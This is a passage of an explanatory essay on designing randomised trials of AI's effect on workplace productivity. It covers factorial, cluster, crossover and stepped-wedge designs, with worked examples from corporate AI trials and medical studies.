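Statisticians call this a factorial design because it crosses two treatments (a colleague and an AI), so that some participants get neither, some get one and some get both. Comparing results across a row of the table gives the effect of AI with the number of people held fixed, and comparing them down a column gives the effect of a colleague with the technology held fixed. A trial that compared only people working alone without AI and pairs working with it would find a gain of 0.392, but could not show how much of it came from the colleague and how much from the AI.

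The design also uses data efficiently, because every proposal helps to estimate both effects. If AI has the same effect on individuals and pairs, we can average the estimates for the two groups, which gives (0.373 + 0.147) / 2 = 0.26. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.42 for this average.

But AI may not be worth the same to both. The difference between its two effects is called the interaction:

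0.147 − 0.373 = −0.226

A negative interaction means AI adds less when you already have a colleague. That would make sense if AI and a colleague both mainly supply knowledge you lack. But here the interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.10, so the trial can't rule out that AI helps pairs as much as individuals.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many people. The average effect is half the sum of the two effects being compared, and the interaction is their full difference, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large.

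The bottom half of the table is most relevant to an employer whose staff already work in teams. For pairs, AI raised quality by an estimated 0.147, with a confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.40 (p = 0.24). The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on pairs only if the true effect was at least about 0.36. The evidence for the main finding, that AI improves performance, comes mostly from people who worked alone.

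### What "matched" means

The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that individuals with AI "matched the performance of teams without AI". The individuals scored 0.128 higher, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.35, so they are unlikely to have done much worse than the teams, and working alone took half as many people. This is good evidence in favour of AI for a firm that wants decent early ideas from as few working days as possible.

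This result is much weaker evidence that the firm can do without the second person. AI matched the benefit of adding one randomly chosen colleague for one day, and that benefit is itself uncertain (the estimate is 0.245, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.48). Nobody had to develop the product afterwards or persuade a factory manager that it could be made.

Other results suggest what a colleague contributes. Participants came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the AI conditions. Pairs with AI were the most likely to write a proposal in the top tenth of all submissions. The rate was 5.8% for people working alone without AI, 1.9 percentage points higher for individuals with AI, and 9.2 points higher for pairs with AI. The difference between pairs and individuals with AI could be due to chance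 (p = 0.06), and the researchers added the top-tenth measure after the main plan.

The limit of five ideas shows how much the design of a fixed task can affect a trial's result. AI is good at producing many ideas, and the researchers blocked that advantage so that they could study quality instead. Without the limit, AI might have looked better, or participants might have been overwhelmed by mediocre suggestions.

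The experiment also had no condition in which AI worked alone. Since many participants kept most of the AI's text, it would help to know how the AI's own proposal would have scored. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends this comparison and calls the difference between a person with AI and the AI alone the "cyborg gap". The condition would be easy to add because it requires no extra participants. If the AI alone had also scored about 0.37, the trial would have shown that GPT-4 could match a pair and that the person working with it added little.

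People with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than those without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. Developers in METR's study, by contrast, overestimated how much AI was helping them. We therefore can't assume that self-reports will always overstate AI's benefits.

### Replacing a colleague with AI

Giving AI to Amira and Ben is a different treatment from replacing Ben with AI. In the Procter & Gamble table, giving AI to a pair raises quality by 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147, and replacing one member with AI raises it by 0.373 − 0.245 = 0.128. The gains happen to be similar, but replacing Ben also frees him for other work.

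Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied replacement on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 2,234 people recruited online to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could do everything in the shared workspace that a human partner could: send messages, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. Independent human raters judged their quality, and the researchers then ran them on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

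Teams of one person and an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two people. They wrote better text but produced worse images. Their advertisements also resembled one another more, which could matter to an agency that needs variety. On X, better text brought more clicks and better images lowered the cost of each click. These effects roughly offset each other, so advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

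One person with an AI can produce 50% more per worker than a human pair and still produce less in total. Suppose two people working together make eight advertisements, or four each. A 50% gain per worker means that one person with an AI makes six. Which arrangement is better depends on what the second person could be doing instead.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from no longer having a human partner. Two strangers have to agree on wording, be polite and wait for each other. Ju and Aral found that people working with AI sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages and 25% more messages about the task. Perhaps someone working alone would also have made more than four advertisements. To find out, the researchers would have needed a condition with one person and no AI, as well as one with two people and an AI to learn what AI does for an existing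 pair. Procter & Gamble's trial had both conditions.

Ju and Aral also examined why the teams differed. Participants who recognised that their partner was an AI focused more on the task and delegated more, and delegation was associated with better text. These comparisons are less secure than the main one because the researchers didn't randomise recognition or delegation, and people who quickly spot an AI may already know how to use one.

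### Comparing a newer model with an older one

A fixed task stops people from withholding work, but they can still refuse to join a trial that might leave them without AI. One way round this is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get.

METR piloted this approach in November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 model or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

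This measure works even when a task has no clear end. A script can nearly always be made to run a little faster, so METR compared how long each group took to reach the same reduction in running time. The ratio of those times may depend on which reduction the researchers choose. Suppose people with the older model cut the running time by 50% in five hours and then make little progress, reaching 52% after eight hours. People with the newer model reach 50% after 4.2 hours and 52% after 4.4. The speed-up is then 8 / 4.4, or about 1.8, at the 52% level, but only 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, at the 50% level. Reporting the ratio at several levels would show whether the choice matters.

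Comparing models makes recruitment easier, because nobody has to give up AI altogether, but it can't show what AI adds to unaided work. Multiplying results from successive trials would recover that estimate only if the task stayed comparable, and people's work changes as models improve. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of engineers who used to spend a lot of time building simple interface components by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work, and they moved on to other things. Multiplying the speed-ups on those components from one model to the next would soon measure AI's effect on a task that hardly anyone still does.

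The same post warns that new models improve most on the tasks that are easiest to use in these trials. Companies train their models on work that is valuable and easy to check, and researchers want tasks that are easy to grade. Making a script run faster fits both descriptions, so the 1.8 may overstate the gain on research that is harder to measure.

Some evidence suggests that a better model can make little difference to everyday output. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises a study of this episode by Yining Hua of Harvard, who found that the downgrade barely changed the developers' merge rates, which track the changes accepted into a codebase. Starting to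 use a coding agent made far more difference than which model it ran on.

This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, the interruption was short, and Hua's study was observational. The studies also measured different outcomes, and faster work can still be delayed in review, as Chen and Stratton found.

### The working method is part of the treatment

A trial measures the effect of AI access together with any training or guidance that comes with it. In the Procter & Gamble trial, participants given AI also received an hour of training and a set of prompts, so a firm that only hands out logins could see a smaller gain.

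An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap compared two ways of working with the same AI tool. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, put 388 employees into 194 pairs and gave everyone Microsoft Copilot. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half had to meet on Teams, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

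Pairs who had to follow the prescribed method wrote worse plans on average, and considerably fewer of them produced a plan at all. Researchers who tested Copilot only with this method might have concluded that the tool was useless for pairs.

The researchers randomised pairs to the two arms, but all the free-form pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the method caused. If people were tired after lunch or the network was slow in one session, that would look exactly like an effect of the method. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, since there would still be only one session per arm. Running both methods in both sessions would have fixed the problem.

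Many people also never used the method. Of the 165 participants Farach and colleagues classified in the afternoon arm, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 worked as instructed. The intention-to-treat result therefore mostly measures what happens when an employer tells people to work this way on a day when the technology fails. That can be useful to know, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works when people follow it.

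The afternoon group then got training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the morning group got ordinary training in Copilot's features. Everyone then wrote a document alone, and the afternoon group's best documents were better than the morning group's. Because the same people received both the prescribed method and the special training, a bad experience with the method could affect how they responded to the training. A factorial design, with half of each group getting each kind of training, would have helped.

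In *Team Production with AI*, Sun (2026) registered a small trial that randomises attitudes to AI instead of access. It assigned 21 students on a summer research programme either to training in how to use AI well or to training about its pitfalls. On ten days, the students would work in new pairs on one-hour coding tasks. Some pairs would have two members with the encouraging training, some one and some none. The mixed pairs can show whether one enthusiastic member is enough to affect the pair.

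The plan has 100 teams, ten for each of ten tasks, but they are all drawn from the same 21 students. Changing partners helps to separate one student's contribution from her partners', but the sample is still 21 students, just as METR's 246 tasks came from only 16 developers.

### How much do new pairs tell us about working teams?

The pairs in these experiments worked together for a day at most. They had no settled division of labour, no backlog of work to review and no experience of each other's mistakes. This is the main objection to the design, and how serious it is depends on the job. Procter & Gamble's managers said that early product ideas normally come from very small teams drawn from both sides of the business, so a one-day workshop resembles that stage fairly closely, but it is little like the work of eight colleagues who have written reports for the same clients for years.

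We don't know whether trials with new pairs overstate or understate AI's effect on long-standing teams. At Procter & Gamble, technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, and this difference disappeared with AI. A long-standing team may already have learned to combine the two points of view, in which case AI has less to add. But it also knows who is good at what, so it could arrange its work around the tool better than a new pair could.

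A trial of a fixed task can miss extra work that AI creates for people outside the task. The AI-assisted proposals at Procter & Gamble were more than twice as long as those written without AI. The trial ended when participants submitted them, so it didn't measure the time a manager would normally spend reading them.

Small groups also leave out much of what happens between colleagues. A team of eight has 28 working relationships (8 × 7 / 2), compared with one in a pair. When a pair shares one screen and one AI, both members have access. This prevents spillover within the pair from distorting the estimate, but it also means a firm can't learn from the trial what would happen if it bought only four licences for a team of eight.

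Researchers could reduce these gaps while keeping the task fixed. They could recruit some pairs who already work together and some who don't, then randomise AI within each kind. This would give a valid estimate of AI's effect on each kind of pair, though it wouldn't prove that familiarity causes any difference between the two effects, since established pairs differ from new ones in other ways. Researchers could also add a reviewer to every group and count the reviewer's time.

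Even then, a day is too short for a review queue to build up. Researchers have to follow teams through their ordinary work to see one.

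## Randomising whole working teams

To watch a review queue build up, researchers can randomly choose some existing teams in which everyone gets AI, leave the other teams without it, and follow both groups for months. In medicine this is called a parallel cluster trial, because the two arms run side by side and each keeps its condition until the end. In *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, Lee, Middleton and Mahar (2024) recommend randomising groups when staff deliver a treatment to a whole group at once, or when people in the same group would pass it on to one another. One of their examples is a trial on bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, that compared targeted help in following a guideline with only sending the guideline out. The researchers randomised hospitals because the help went to whole hospitals.

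AI may work in the same way. If all eight people in a team have it, they can agree to stop taking minutes, drop a weekly meeting, let juniors write the first drafts that seniors used to write, or send the reviewer a summary with every report. One person with a licence can't make most of these changes alone. If much of AI's benefit or harm comes from reorganising work, a trial that gives AI to scattered individuals won't measure that part of its effect. This matters both to employers buying licences for everyone and to regulators estimating AI's effect on a whole industry.

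### What the Copilot experiment found

The experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* is often relevant to this argument, although it randomised individuals. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and each firm gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of its participants, chosen at random, for up to six months. The researchers used software logs to measure how people spent their time, but they couldn't see the content of the work, so they couldn't measure its quality.

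At that stage, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. The table gives the intention-to-treat effects, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of a licence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −1.66 to −0.92 |
| Working blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +1.03 to +1.85 |
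| Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.17 |

People spent over an hour less on email each week but no less time in meetings. The meeting result is quite precise, since the interval excludes a fall of more than about a minute a week. People used Copilot in Teams more than in any other application, so they were not ignoring it in meetings.

The researchers' preferred explanation is coordination, since shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement, while you can change how you handle your own inbox alone. They also consider that Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so people held more of them, which cancelled out any time saved. They think this is less likely because time in recurring meetings didn't change, while people with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without asking anyone.

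One result fits the coordination explanation less well. Documents with several contributors took about 42 hours less to complete, from an average of 288 hours, though the interval is wide, at roughly 10 to 73 hours. Documents with a single author took as long as before. Perhaps Copilot helped the main author keep up with colleagues' edits, which again doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

If Copilot's effects depend on coordination, they should differ where more colleagues have it. The researchers split participants by the share of close colleagues with a licence and found no significant differences. But they didn't randomise that share, and even in the group with the higher share, most colleagues didn't have Copilot.

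The experiment supports only the conclusion that giving Copilot to someone whose colleagues mostly lack it saves time on email and leaves meeting time unchanged. It doesn't show whether AI would affect meetings or shorten them if everyone on a team had it, because nobody in the experiment worked in a team like that.

### Trials that assigned AI by team

Randomised trials of AI on existing teams are rare. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) includes the largest example, in its analysis of trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at three companies. Microsoft randomly assigned 1,130 developers by team and another 616 individually. The teams averaged 6.2 developers, which makes about 180 teams, far more than most firms could supply. The trial began in September 2022, when the tool mainly suggested the next few lines of code.

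Most of the teams offered AI had few members who used it. Microsoft invited people by email, and only 8.5% of the treated group signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders the following February raised this to 42.5%, or two to three people in a team of six. By April, developers in the control group were asking for the tool, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering AI to whole teams much more than that of whole teams using it.

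Over the first 29 weeks, developers assigned to get Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests, though the interval ran from about 4% fewer to 11% more. The study's better-known figure, a 26% increase, pools the three companies and estimates the effect on people who adopted the tool. Such an estimate is doubtful in a team because non-adopters review adopters' code.

Cui and colleagues also measured output per developer, not per team. Their closest measure to a team outcome is the time from submitting a pull request to merging it, which depends on reviewers as well as the author. At Microsoft, assignment to Copilot lengthened this time by an estimated 9%, but the interval ran from 7% shorter to 25% longer, so we can't tell whether reviews slowed down.

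An electronics manufacturer in the same study also assigned access by team, but it staggered the start dates over about six weeks, after which everyone had the tool. This left little time to compare teams with and without it.

Some newer trials study collaboration, but in newly formed pairs rather than existing teams. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) describes a registered trial that will run until February 2027 with 110 pairs and 110 individuals hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Half the pairs and half the individuals will have AI. The researchers plan to record how often people consult their partner and a supervisor, and whether they do so before or after drafting their own part. A trial of existing teams could use the same measures to see whether AI changes how people divide the work.

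### Running a trial in the example firm

The firm with 24 teams of eight could run a six-month parallel trial, measuring for three months before assignment and three months after.

The firm first has to decide who belongs to which team. The organisation chart may be misleading, so the firm could check it against records of who actually works together. The Copilot researchers similarly identified close colleagues from meetings, calls, emails, chats and shared documents. If one manager reviews reports from two teams, the firm should treat both as a single cluster, because a large number of drafts from one team would delay reviews for the other. The firm then fixes the list of members before anyone knows which teams will get AI.

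Next the firm measures each team's output for three months as a baseline. Some teams always produce more than others, and subtracting each team's baseline from its later output removes much of that difference. If the correlation between a team's output in the two periods is 0.7, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 times the variance of output in one period. The 24 teams then give as much precision as 40 teams without a baseline. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction adds more noise than it removes, and the firm should use a regression that gives the baseline less weight.

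With so few teams, random assignment can still produce unbalanced arms. If six of the 24 teams handle the most difficult clients, there is a 15% chance that at least five of them land in the same arm. The firm can prevent this by stratifying, which means grouping similar teams and randomising within each group, so that three of the six get AI. Or it can pair teams with similar clients and output, and flip a coin for each pair. Pairing gives a closer match, but if one team drops out, its partner is hard to use as well. With strata of four or six teams, the remaining teams can still be compared if one drops out.

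Someone with no stake in the result should assign all the teams at once, after every manager has agreed to accept either arm.

Both arms then need support. Licences alone may not lead to much use, as Microsoft's trial showed. At Accenture, another company that Cui and colleagues studied, developers got training and encouragement from managers, and adoption passed 60% within a couple of months. In the Microsoft 365 experiment, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than their earlier working habits did. If our firm also helps its AI teams to reorganise their work, the control teams should get similar help with the tools they already have. Otherwise the trial measures the combined effect of AI and the reorganisation. The firm may want to know that combined effect, but it then has to state that this is what the trial measures.

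For three months after assignment, the firm follows everyone on the original list, including people who never open the AI. If people leave a team, the firm should still divide the team's output by its original eight members. Otherwise, losing a slow worker would look like a gain in productivity.

The simplest analysis uses one number per team, the change in its monthly output. Suppose Amira's team finished 60 reports per month before the trial and 66 with AI, while the team paired with it went from 58 to 60 without AI. This pair's estimate is (66 − 60) − (60 − 58) = 4 reports per month. The average of the 12 pairs' estimates is the estimated effect, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

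### Which outcomes belong to a team

Finished work is the obvious outcome to measure, and the firm should count a report as finished only when the client has it. For example, a team might draft 60 reports a month, which is the most its manager has time to check. With AI, the team drafts 78, or 30% more, but the manager still approves 60, so clients receive no more reports than before. The other 18 drafts join a queue each month. After three months, 54 are waiting, which is almost a month of the manager's work.

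The team's output could even fall. If AI-assisted drafts take 10% longer to check, the manager can check only about 55 a month, so the team's output falls by 9% even though each member produces 30% more drafts. A trial that counted drafts per person would measure the 30% gain and miss the fall in team output.

The manager might also use AI to check reports faster, which is a good reason to include reviewers in the team and give them access. Or the team might notice the queue and ask Ben to spend half his week reviewing. The team's output could then rise even though his own would fall. In an analysis of individuals, AI would appear to have made Ben less productive.

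However, clients may not want more reports. If they order 60 a month, a faster team can't deliver 78, so the benefit appears as shorter hours or less delay. The firm should therefore record the hours everyone spends on the reports, including the manager.

Delay to delivery runs from the client's request to the finished report. The share of requested reports that reach the client within, say, 30 days, counting unfinished reports as late, is a safer measure than the average delay of delivered reports. The average leaves out everything still in the queue, so if AI lengthens the queue, the AI arm will look faster than it is.

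Defects are harder to count. A rushed manager finds fewer mistakes in the same set of drafts, so the number caught in review could fall as quality gets worse. Client complaints are more meaningful but may arrive after the trial. The firm could ask experts from outside the teams to check a random sample of delivered reports without telling them which arm each came from.

When a trial measures several outcomes, one will often look good by chance. The firm should choose a main outcome in advance, perhaps the number of reports delivered on time and without serious errors, and use the others to explain the result. If individual drafting speeds up but delivery doesn't, and the review queue grows, the firm has learned that it needs more reviewing capacity before it buys more licences.

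### When people join or move after assignment

Random assignment makes the teams with AI and the teams without it comparable on average, but it can't keep their members comparable if who joins or leaves later depends on which teams got AI.

Puffer, Torgerson and Watson described a version of this problem in medicine in 2003, where clinics often recruit patients after learning which arm they are in. In a hypothetical trial of a back-pain programme that has no effect, 80% of patients with mild pain and 40% of those with severe pain recover regardless of treatment. The control clinics recruit equal numbers of each, so 60% of their patients recover. Doctors at the other clinics are keen on the programme and mostly invite people they expect to do well, so three quarters of their patients have mild pain and 70% recover. The programme appears to raise recovery by 10 percentage points, and adding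 more clinics with equally keen doctors wouldn't remove this bias.

The best remedy is to enrol patients before randomising the clinics. If patients arrive only after randomisation, someone who doesn't know the clinic's assignment can recruit them, or the trial can include every eligible patient in the clinic's records.

People in a firm can transfer between teams, which can bias a trial. Suppose that AI has no effect and that two teams, one with AI and one without, each finish 60 reports a month. Amira is in the control team and finishes 9 reports a month. She likes new tools, so she swaps places with someone in the AI team who finishes 6. The AI team now produces 63 reports and the control team 57, a difference of about 10% caused by the swap alone.

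If the firm bought AI for everyone, there would be no teams without it for workers to leave. The transfers would therefore be a product of the trial, and the firm shouldn't count them as a benefit of AI.

For outcomes measured person by person, the firm can still analyse Amira as part of the control arm, even though she now uses AI. This preserves the comparison between the original groups, though it will usually shrink the estimated effect. It works poorly for team output, because Amira's work now passes through a different team's reviewer and mixes with other people's drafts. It is better to prevent the move. The firm could pause voluntary transfers for three months and fill vacancies by a rule fixed in advance, such as sending each new hire to the team that has waited longest. It should also report how many people joined and left in each arm.

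Leaving out everyone who moves can bias the result if AI affects who moves. Cui and colleagues report in their appendix that they excluded 16 of 1,538 software developers at Microsoft who had switched organisations. The bias there is probably small because only about 1% of the sample is missing. It could be much larger in a firm of 192 people where the most enthusiastic are also the most likely to move.

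### Giving each team both conditions

In a cluster crossover trial, every team works both with and without AI, in a random order. Twelve of the firm's teams would work with AI for three months and then without it for three, while the other twelve would do the reverse. The trial compares each team with itself, which cancels out lasting differences between teams, much as randomising tasks cancels out differences between workers.

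Crossover trials can be far more precise than parallel trials. In the parallel trial, if AI adds 4 reports a month, the AI teams' output changes by 4 more than the control teams'. In the crossover, output rises by 4 in the teams that gain AI and falls by 4 in the teams that lose it, so the changes differ by 8. Because the noise is the same in both trials, doubling the difference improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of teams. The crossover with 24 teams is therefore as precise as a parallel trial with 96 teams over the same six months.

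That calculation assumes that AI stops affecting a team as soon as the firm takes it away. Statisticians call any effect that remains carryover. Lee and colleagues describe SCOPE-DKA, a trial that compared two intravenous fluids for people in intensive care with a severe complication of diabetes. Each cluster used one fluid for six months and then switched to the other after a one-month gap, called a washout, to let the effect of the first wear off.

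A month may be long enough for the effects of a fluid to wear off, but a team won't forget what it learned in that time. Reports written with AI remain in the shared folder as templates, and a meeting that the team dropped may stay dropped. If AI adds 6 reports a month and teams still produce 2 of those 6 after losing access, the teams that had AI first show a difference of 4 between their two periods, the others show 6, and the trial's estimate is 5 rather than 6. Carryover can also exaggerate the effect. If people lose practice at writing unaided, as the students with the plain GPT-4 tutor may have done, the team will do worse in the months after AI than if it had never had it.

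The first three months are a valid parallel trial on their own, since no team has switched yet. But if the firm has to use only those months, it loses the extra precision of the crossover.

Teams might also refuse to give up AI for part of a trial. Lee and colleagues advise using crossovers only for treatments that are easy to introduce and remove. AI is easy to remove technically, but METR couldn't find enough developers willing to do even half their tasks without it. Making a whole team give up AI for three months, after the team has reorganised its work, could cause more disruption than the absence of AI itself. I would use this design mainly to compare two AI assistants, or two versions of one. Every team would then have an assistant in both periods, just as the hospitals had a fluid to use in both.

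### What whole-team trials cost

Randomising teams leaves the firm with 24 separate units instead of 192, which reduces precision through the design effect and makes ordinary events matter more. If one of 12 AI teams loses its biggest client, that affects a twelfth of the arm at once. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier trial at Accenture that the company abandoned after it laid off 42% of the participating developers. Those layoffs were balanced between the arms, but in a trial with only a few teams per arm, they could easily fall mostly on one.

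Real teams also differ in size, so the average effect per team can differ from the average effect per employee. Suppose half the teams have four people and gain 20% from AI, and the other half have 12 people and gain nothing. The average gain is 10% across teams but only 5% when each team is weighted by its size, because three quarters of employees are in the large teams. A firm paying for each licence will usually care more about the second figure. The firm should choose which average to use before seeing the results, because the choice can make this much difference.

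Managers may be the biggest obstacle to randomising whole teams. Lee and colleagues list clusters' reluctance to be in the control arm among the main limits on cluster trials. A manager who refuses can withdraw all eight members of a team, whereas a worker who refuses removes only one person. If managers who are keen on AI refuse before assignment, the remaining teams can still give an unbiased result, though only for teams whose managers were willing to wait. If they withdraw after learning that they won't get AI, the control arm loses its most enthusiastic teams, which biases the comparison.

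The firm can promise control teams access on a fixed date, which makes the wait easier to accept. Managers prefer a short wait, but a review queue may take months to grow, so a short trial could miss it. At the companies that Cui and colleagues studied, the length of each trial depended partly on whether its coordinator could persuade managers to postpone the tool. At the electronics manufacturer, no group would go without the tool for long, so the company gave it to every team and randomised the start dates.

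## Introducing AI to teams in random order

A company that gives its teams an AI tool in stages can turn the rollout into a trial by choosing the order of the teams at random. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, all teams start without AI and receive it at different times until every team has it. The electronics manufacturer used a hurried version of this design, with a rollout that lasted six weeks.

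Firms often deploy AI in phases because they can't train everyone in the same week. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse these rollouts, which cost little to study because many companies would stagger them anyway. Paskov and colleagues list this comment under natural experiments, in which practical limits such as infrastructure set the order. A firm that already plans to stagger its rollout can instead randomise the order for little extra cost.

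It is also easier to persuade managers to accept this design, because every team eventually gets AI and a random draw is a fairer way to decide the order than lobbying.

### The schedule for the example firm

The firm could randomly divide its 24 teams into four groups of six and run the trial for five months. In the table, 1 means a group has AI and 0 means it doesn't.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
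|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe a trial in Washington State with the same structure. Under the policy being tested, people with chlamydia or gonorrhoea would receive medicine, or vouchers for it, to pass on to their sexual partners. Twenty-four county health districts were to adopt the policy, six at a time, at six-month intervals. An earlier trial that randomised individual patients had found fewer repeat infections, and the county health commissioners had already agreed to adopt the policy everywhere. The remaining question was how much it would reduce infection across a whole population. Firms are in a similar position if they know that AI speeds up drafting but not how it affects a team's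 finished work.

The schedule allows two kinds of comparison, which *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) calls vertical and horizontal. A vertical comparison is between different teams in the same month. In month 3, for example, the firm can compare groups A and B, which have AI, with groups C and D, which don't. A horizontal comparison is between the same team before and after it gets AI. As in a crossover trial, comparing a team with itself adds precision. But only the vertical comparison is randomised, because each team's months with AI always come after its months without it.

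### Separating the AI from the calendar

Most analyses combine the two comparisons in one model. The standard version comes from Hussey and Hughes:

Y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + θX_ij + ε_ij

Y_ij is the output of team i in month j, and μ is a constant that sets the overall level. The team term, α_i, is how far team i's output usually is above or below the average. The period term, β_j, is the effect of anything that raises or lowers every team's output in month j, such as a holiday or a rush of orders. X_ij is the 0 or 1 from the table, θ is the effect of AI, and ε_ij is the remaining random variation.

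Leaving out the period term β_j can make a useless AI appear to raise output. Suppose the AI has no effect, but growing demand raises every team's output by one report a month, from 60 in month 1 to 64 in month 5. Group A averages 60 reports a month before it gets AI and 62.5 afterwards. Group D averages 61.5 before and 64 afterwards. All four groups show a gain of 2.5 reports, so an analysis without the period term would estimate the AI's effect as 2.5 reports. Hussey and Hughes show that the size of this bias doesn't depend on the true effect, so if the AI added 4 reports, the estimate would be 6.5.

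The period term removes the bias by using the other groups to measure the trend. Between months 2 and 3, only group B gains access. Its output rises by one report, but so does every other group's, so the estimated effect of the AI is zero. Group A serves as a comparison even though it already has AI. This comparison is valid only if the AI's effect doesn't grow with use.

The model also assumes that every team follows the same trend over time. If half the teams write tax reports and are busiest in January, one β for January won't fit both halves. Hussey and Hughes suggest sorting teams into strata with similar expected trends and giving each stratum its own β for each period.

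Matching Michigan, a programme that ran in English intensive care units from 2009 to 2011, shows how big a trend can be. It tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, by copying a project in Michigan that had reported a steep fall. More than 200 units joined in four waves, though not in random order. Over 20 months the infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

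Each new wave of units joined with an infection rate close to the one the previous wave had reached after its training, so the units still waiting had been improving too. The decline didn't speed up after training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell in parallel. From a simple before-and-after study, researchers would have concluded that the programme had succeeded.

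English hospitals were under heavy pressure to cut infections in those years, and much of the fall probably came from that wider effort. The programme may still have helped, because it published its methods on a website from the start and waiting units could copy them. Teams waiting for AI can similarly start using it before their scheduled date.

### The design's record in medicine

Medical researchers first used this design in the Gambia in 1986. A new vaccine protected children against hepatitis B, but nobody knew whether it would prevent the liver cancer that the infection can cause decades later. The country couldn't afford or organise vaccination everywhere at once, so immunisation teams began giving the vaccine one after another over four years.

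*The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a progress paper from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, reports that the study recruited 124,577 children, of whom 61,065 received the hepatitis vaccine. Researchers would need to tell the two groups apart in adulthood. One way was by the scar from the routine tuberculosis vaccination, which vaccinators gave on the left forearm to children who received the hepatitis vaccine and on the right forearm to those who didn't.

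In 2014, IARC expected to be able to measure the effect on cancer by 2017, about three decades after the first vaccinations. IARC could wait that long because the children who had missed the vaccine remained a comparison group after the rollout ended. In the example firm, no team is left without AI once group D gets it in month 5, so the trial can't measure any effect that takes longer than the rollout to appear.

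Researchers were slow to adopt the design. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, found only 12 studies or protocols that used it. *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* reports more than 200 new papers a year since 2021.

Many of these trials test changes in how staff work, which are more like an AI rollout than a vaccine is. PROUST, a French trial, tested a transition nurse who prepared patients aged 75 or over to go home, then visited and phoned them for four weeks. *Impact of a transition nurse program* (Occelli, Touzet and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for six clusters of geriatric units to start the program one at a time, two months apart.

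Of the patients who had the nurse, 15.5% made an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 17.6% of the others, a relative reduction of 12%. The main analysis, which allowed for differences between clusters, put the reduction at 39% (a hazard ratio of 0.61), but the result was still compatible with no effect (p = 0.09). The gap between the two estimates shows how much a result can depend on the analysis.

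PROUST was also too small to settle the question. As planned, it had only a 70% chance of detecting a drop in the return rate from 20% to 10%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Even that 70% relied on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. Occelli and colleagues justified the test by arguing that the nurse was unlikely to increase readmissions. Designers of AI trials shouldn't rely on this argument, because METR's first trial found a slowdown where forecasters had expected a speed-up.

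Reviews of the medical literature suggest that researchers often handle changes over time poorly. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* (Davey, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2015) examined ten trials published between 2010 and 2014. Nine accounted for time in some way. Only six reported how the outcome had changed over time, so readers of the other four couldn't judge how much adjusting for time mattered.

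Later trials were not obviously better. Among 160 trials published from 2016 to 2022, 119 (74%) clearly adjusted for time. In the rest, the reported effect may include a trend like the 2.5 reports above. Only 13 allowed for results from the same cluster being less alike in different periods than in the same period. The basic Hussey–Hughes model assumes they are equally alike, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

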